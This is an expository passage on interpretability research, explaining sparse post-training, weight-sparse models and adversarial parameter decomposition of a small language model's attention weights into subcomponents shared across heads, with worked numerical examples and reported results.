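Researchers can also train or retrain the whole model to use fewer connections, instead of building a substitute for a layer. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added gates that can close attention connections completely, then retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to use as few connections as possible. On average, GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its connections open and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50, while OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent open and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Explaining 90 per cent of a behaviour took as few as a quarter of the heads. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. Their circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary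 models with the same loss, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually. But weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A sparse model is also a different model from the dense one, so if retraining moves a job from four heads into one, the result doesn't show how the original model divided it. Gao and colleagues have, however, begun training sparse models to match an existing dense model layer by layer.

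Small circuits can be misleading descriptions even of the sparse models they are pruned from. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found a head that attended strongly to a person's name in the full model but equally to all tokens in the pruned circuit. Normalisation can also hide the loss of weak signals during pruning. Suppose ten components each write 0.1 towards the right answer, in a residual vector of length 5. If pruning removes nine of them and enough other material to shrink the vector's length to 0.5, the remaining signal is still a fifth of that length, and normalisation restores it to full strength. When the replication kept the scaling at its original values, it needed much larger circuits to reach the same performance.

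## Decomposing attention weights across heads

Parameter decomposition splits a model's own weight matrices into parts that add up to the original weights. A part can span several heads, because the query weights of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, as do their key, value and output weights. By contrast, a replacement layer imitates the original layer with new weights, and a sparse model is a different model.

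*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire and elsewhere, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

### Splitting a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder $\Delta$ that training keeps small:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

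When the matrix acts on an activation $x$, each subcomponent computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so their directions can overlap like those of dictionary features.

Any matrix has endlessly many splits of this kind. VPD looks for one in which the model needs few subcomponents on any given token. A second network, trained at the same time, reads the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove it, completely or partly, without changing the output. To enforce this, training multiplies each subcomponent by

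$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

The multiplier is always 1 when $g$ is 1, but can be anything from 0 to 1 when $g$ is 0. Training penalises any change the multipliers cause in the model's output probabilities. Training picks some values of $r$ at random, and an adversary adjusts others to make the output as wrong as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage subcomponents that the model needs very often.

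This method is well suited to the ten heads that each write 0.1 along the same direction. If they always write together, a single subcomponent of the output matrix can read from all ten and write the total of 1.0.

### Why every combination has to work

A simpler test would be to remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the output stays the same. But a decomposition can pass that test with subcomponents that have nothing to do with how the model works. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional signal unchanged, and its inputs always have length 1 and point at 0°, 60° or 120°. The natural decomposition has one subcomponent for each axis, and two of the three inputs need both. An invented alternative has one subcomponent for each input, which copies only the part of the signal along that input's direction. Each input needs only one subcomponent, so this decomposition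 looks sparser. The three subcomponents add up to 1.5 times the original matrix, so $\Delta$ has to subtract the extra half.

For the input at 0°, the correct output is (1, 0). The invented decomposition gives:

| Parts left on | Output |
|---|---|
| The 0° subcomponent only | (1, 0) |
| All three and $\Delta$ | (1, 0) |
| All three without $\Delta$ | (1.5, 0) |
| The 0° and 60° subcomponents | (1.25, 0.43) |
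| The 0° subcomponent and $\Delta$ | (0.5, 0) |

The alternative decomposition passes the simple test but fails when only some of the supposedly irrelevant parts are on. The natural decomposition passes in every case because the subcomponent for the other axis has zero activation on this input. The same rule also detects two subcomponents that cancel each other. Removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

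Transcoders have no such safeguard, and a larger transcoder often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same model's MLP layers, and the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the total. The number of subcomponents VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they gave it eight times as many.

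They also compared the write directions of small and large decompositions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. For transcoders that each replace one layer, 57 per cent of the small version's features had more than one match in the large version, compared with 2.7 per cent of VPD's subcomponents. This second comparison is weaker evidence because many VPD subcomponents probably had no match at all. When the team ran VPD on the same model with different random seeds, a subcomponent's write direction had an average similarity of only 0.48 to its nearest counterpart, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way.

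The low agreement between seeds also means another run could divide the same weights differently. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a model may have many equally valid decompositions.

The stricter test also changes what a circuit looks like. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this answer with everything else removed. They found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But when an adversary could restore any of the others, wholly or partly, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included an adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. They conclude that most other methods of finding subnetworks may produce unfaithful ones. The six subcomponents were still informative, since they closely matched the two strongest pathways in the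 larger graph, but they didn't explain how the model suppresses other answers.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and an average token needed 205. The original model's loss was 2.71. Randomly reducing the unimportant subcomponents raised the loss to 2.84, about the level the model had reached after 27 per cent of its training. Removing them raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the team rounded the importances.

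The decomposition is less robust to an adversary that searches for the worst combination. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 search steps, 3.8 with 80, and 40 with 320.

A decomposition need not completely resist an adversary that chooses which unused subcomponents to remove, because the adversary can turn harmless noise into a large signal. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, with random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.3 in magnitude, but if the adversary removes all the negative ones, the sum becomes about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect in their evaluation by making the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tailor them to the noise in any one text. They don't know how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have.

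Editing a subcomponent also tests whether it does what its label suggests. When the team changed the write direction of one MLP subcomponent that was active on the eyes of emoticons, the model began completing emoticons with "o", as in a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. In a hackathon project on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, results improved when the author tuned just the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

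### One pair of subcomponents, every head's score

In the attention layers, splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention scores. Let $u^h_c$ be the slice of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$. The model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys relative to each other by an amount that depends on their distance $\tau$. Writing $R_\tau$ for that rotation, and leaving out the scaling constant and normalisation, head $h$ gives position $j$ the score

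$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot R_\tau u^h_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. Only the middle factor depends on the head. Suppose a query subcomponent reads 2 from the current token and a key subcomponent reads 3 from an earlier one. If the middle factor is 0.5 in one head, 0.2 in another and 0 in a third, the pair adds 3, 1.2 and 0 to their scores. Removing either subcomponent removes all these contributions together. QK attributions and singular vectors, by contrast, break down the score of one head at a time.

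Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures based on this formula. The static interaction strength is the middle factor, rescaled by the lengths of $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ and given the sign it usually has in practice. It measures how strongly the weights connect a pair in each head and at each distance. The data-dependent interaction strength is the whole product, the amount the pair adds to a score on a particular text.

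To compare heads, the team standardised the static strengths within each head, because each head has its own softmax. This hides differences in the scale of scores between heads. Doubling all of a head's scores makes its attention sharper, so a pair can have the same standardised strength in two heads but move much more attention in one of them.

The team mainly studied layer 1, the second of the four layers, which has six heads of 128 dimensions each. VPD found 15 live subcomponents in its query matrix, 48 in its key matrix, 226 in its value matrix and 97 in its output matrix. Many had recognisable roles. One key subcomponent was important only on newlines and end-of-text markers, and one value subcomponent was active on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Every query and key subcomponent had weight in more than one head, and the value and output subcomponents were spread similarly.

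Weights spread across several heads are weak evidence that those heads share a computation. Training rarely makes weights exactly zero, and VPD doesn't penalise a subcomponent for extending into more heads. Even a large slice of a query subcomponent has no effect in a head where no key slice lines up with it. The team therefore looked at what particular pairs of query and key subcomponents do.

### Attending to recent tokens

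The query subcomponent q:316 and the key subcomponent k:329 have the largest weights in their matrices. q:316 is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and k:329 on 99.8 per cent. Because they are nearly always active, they can't select tokens by content, but the rotation lets them select by distance.

For example, take one plane in which the two slices line up exactly when the key is one token back and turn apart by half a radian for each further token. If their product is 4 when aligned, the pair's contributions are:

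| Tokens back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | −1.7 |

A head with 128 dimensions has 64 such planes turning at different speeds, so it can combine them into a sharper preference.

In the real model, this pair's static strength was highest at short distances in several heads. One of them, head 1, is a typical previous-token head, with about 60 per cent of its attention on the preceding token. All the others except head 4 also showed at least weak previous-token behaviour.

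Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average pattern, partly because most of them act on only a fraction of tokens and could hardly change an average. Removing q:316 also breaks its connections with other keys, so a more specific test subtracted only the contribution of q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores on individual prompts. This also eliminated the attention to recent tokens in the heads that had shown it, which is good evidence that one pair of subcomponents controls this behaviour in several heads.

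The heads don't appear to copy the same information from those tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read from, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary most. These parts overlapped about as much as they would for random matrices, or slightly less, while the parts the heads write to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. The differences were small, but they are consistent with several heads together copying more of a token's content than one head could, since each head can read only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

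### Attending to punctuation

The same query subcomponent also pairs with k:119, which is important on 16 per cent of tokens. These are mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair interacts most strongly at longer distances, so it directs attention back to earlier boundaries in the text.

Nearly every head shows the interaction, but its range varies by head. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to closer ones. Head 2 attends only mildly to very recent ones, and head 1 mainly increases a boundary token's attention to itself. In some heads, the pair's contribution may be hard to see in the final attention pattern because other pairs compete with it.

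A model could use this to track which bracket it has to close. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The circuit the team found for this prediction includes q:316 at "v" and both k:329 and k:119 at "<". Removing the circuit's five layer-1 output subcomponents at "v" reduced the probability to 0.015. The prediction therefore requires information that layer 1 moves, but the test doesn't separate the contribution of k:119 from that of k:329, or show whether moving that information requires more than one head.

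### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

The third behaviour depends much more on content. The query subcomponent q:308 reads strongly from linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. It is just as active in "she is", but is usually not needed there.

The formula for the scores explains the difference, because a query has no effect unless a key matches it. Two key subcomponents match q:308 strongly: k:218, which is active on "it", and k:485, which is most active on "there" but also active on "here" and "it". If q:308 has an activation of 3 but neither key subcomponent is active on the earlier tokens, their products are zero.

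The detector is crude enough that a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two pairs also overlap, since both respond to "it is", and they tend to move similar information. Four value subcomponents were especially likely to be important alongside either key, while another was associated only with k:485.

This behaviour is spread across fewer heads than the other two. It is strongest in head 3 and weaker in head 5, and the other heads contribute almost nothing. The team's evidence for it is the interaction strengths and the predicted importances. They removed q:316 and measured the effect on attention, but they don't report doing the same with the subcomponents behind this behaviour.

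### Shared weights and unreadable heads

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes attention as a persistent bottleneck and says no earlier method could automatically identify computations across several heads. Lorsa and the multi-token transcoders had already learned units that span heads, but those units were parts of a substitute layer. VPD's advance is to find such units in the original weights, including the weights that determine where the heads attend.

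Several heads can share a subcomponent without working together. Suppose five heads attend to recent tokens for separate purposes, and all compute their queries from the same constant part of the residual stream. Separate subcomponents for the five heads would all be important on every token. Merging them into one would give exactly the same weights and lower the importance penalty, so VPD would favor the merged version. The result for q:316 shows that the heads share an input direction, but not that later layers depend on their combined output.

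A reader of the Alignment Forum post announcing VPD raised a related concern, that the method depends on components affecting only a small share of tokens. VPD can find a subcomponent that the model needs on nearly every token, such as q:316. But if the model needs several mechanisms in the same layer on every token, the pattern of when it needs them is of little use for telling them apart.

The previous-token behaviour is also readable from individual heads. Head 1 visibly attends to the previous token, and so do several other heads. The decomposition adds a common cause for these patterns, but this isn't the kind of example that Luger and colleagues asked for, because the patterns were already visible. Punctuation is a better candidate for a feature hidden in weak activations, because some heads contribute only weakly and other pairs partly hide their contributions. But nobody has shown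 that those weak contributions add up to something the model uses.

The decomposition also doesn't establish attention superposition, which would need more computations than heads. It has 15 query subcomponents in six heads, but a subcomponent isn't necessarily a whole computation. For example, q:316 takes part in two behaviours, and k:218 and k:485 have overlapping functions. A single head with 128 dimensions could also hold 15 separate query directions. There could still be a shortage of attention patterns, because each head has only one pattern at a time.

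### Scale, cost and weak signals

The decomposed model is tiny by current standards, with only 28 million parameters excluding its embeddings, which the team left out. The network that predicts causal importance is much larger, at roughly 540 million parameters based on its published dimensions. Training VPD also took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model itself. In May 2026 the authors described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, although Goodfire expected it to need further changes.

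The attention analysis is narrow as well. The researchers studied three behaviours in one layer by hand and, except in a few example circuits, didn't examine how attention subcomponents in different layers work together. Layer 1 was also the easiest to survey, with 848 live subcomponents across its attention and MLP matrices, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the other layers. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the number they read was positive or negative.

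VPD also has a cut-off, because causal importance works mostly as a yes-or-no judgement. Suppose 100 weak writes each add 0.01 to a logit. If they all come from one matrix and always occur together along one direction, a single subcomponent can hold the total of 1.0. If they read from unrelated directions or come from different layers, VPD has to either mark many subcomponents as important or leave an error in the output. A high enough importance penalty would make VPD drop the signal. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the single cut-off with an adjustable one. An analyst could then start with the few most important subcomponents and add weaker ones until the description reproduces the model's full performance.
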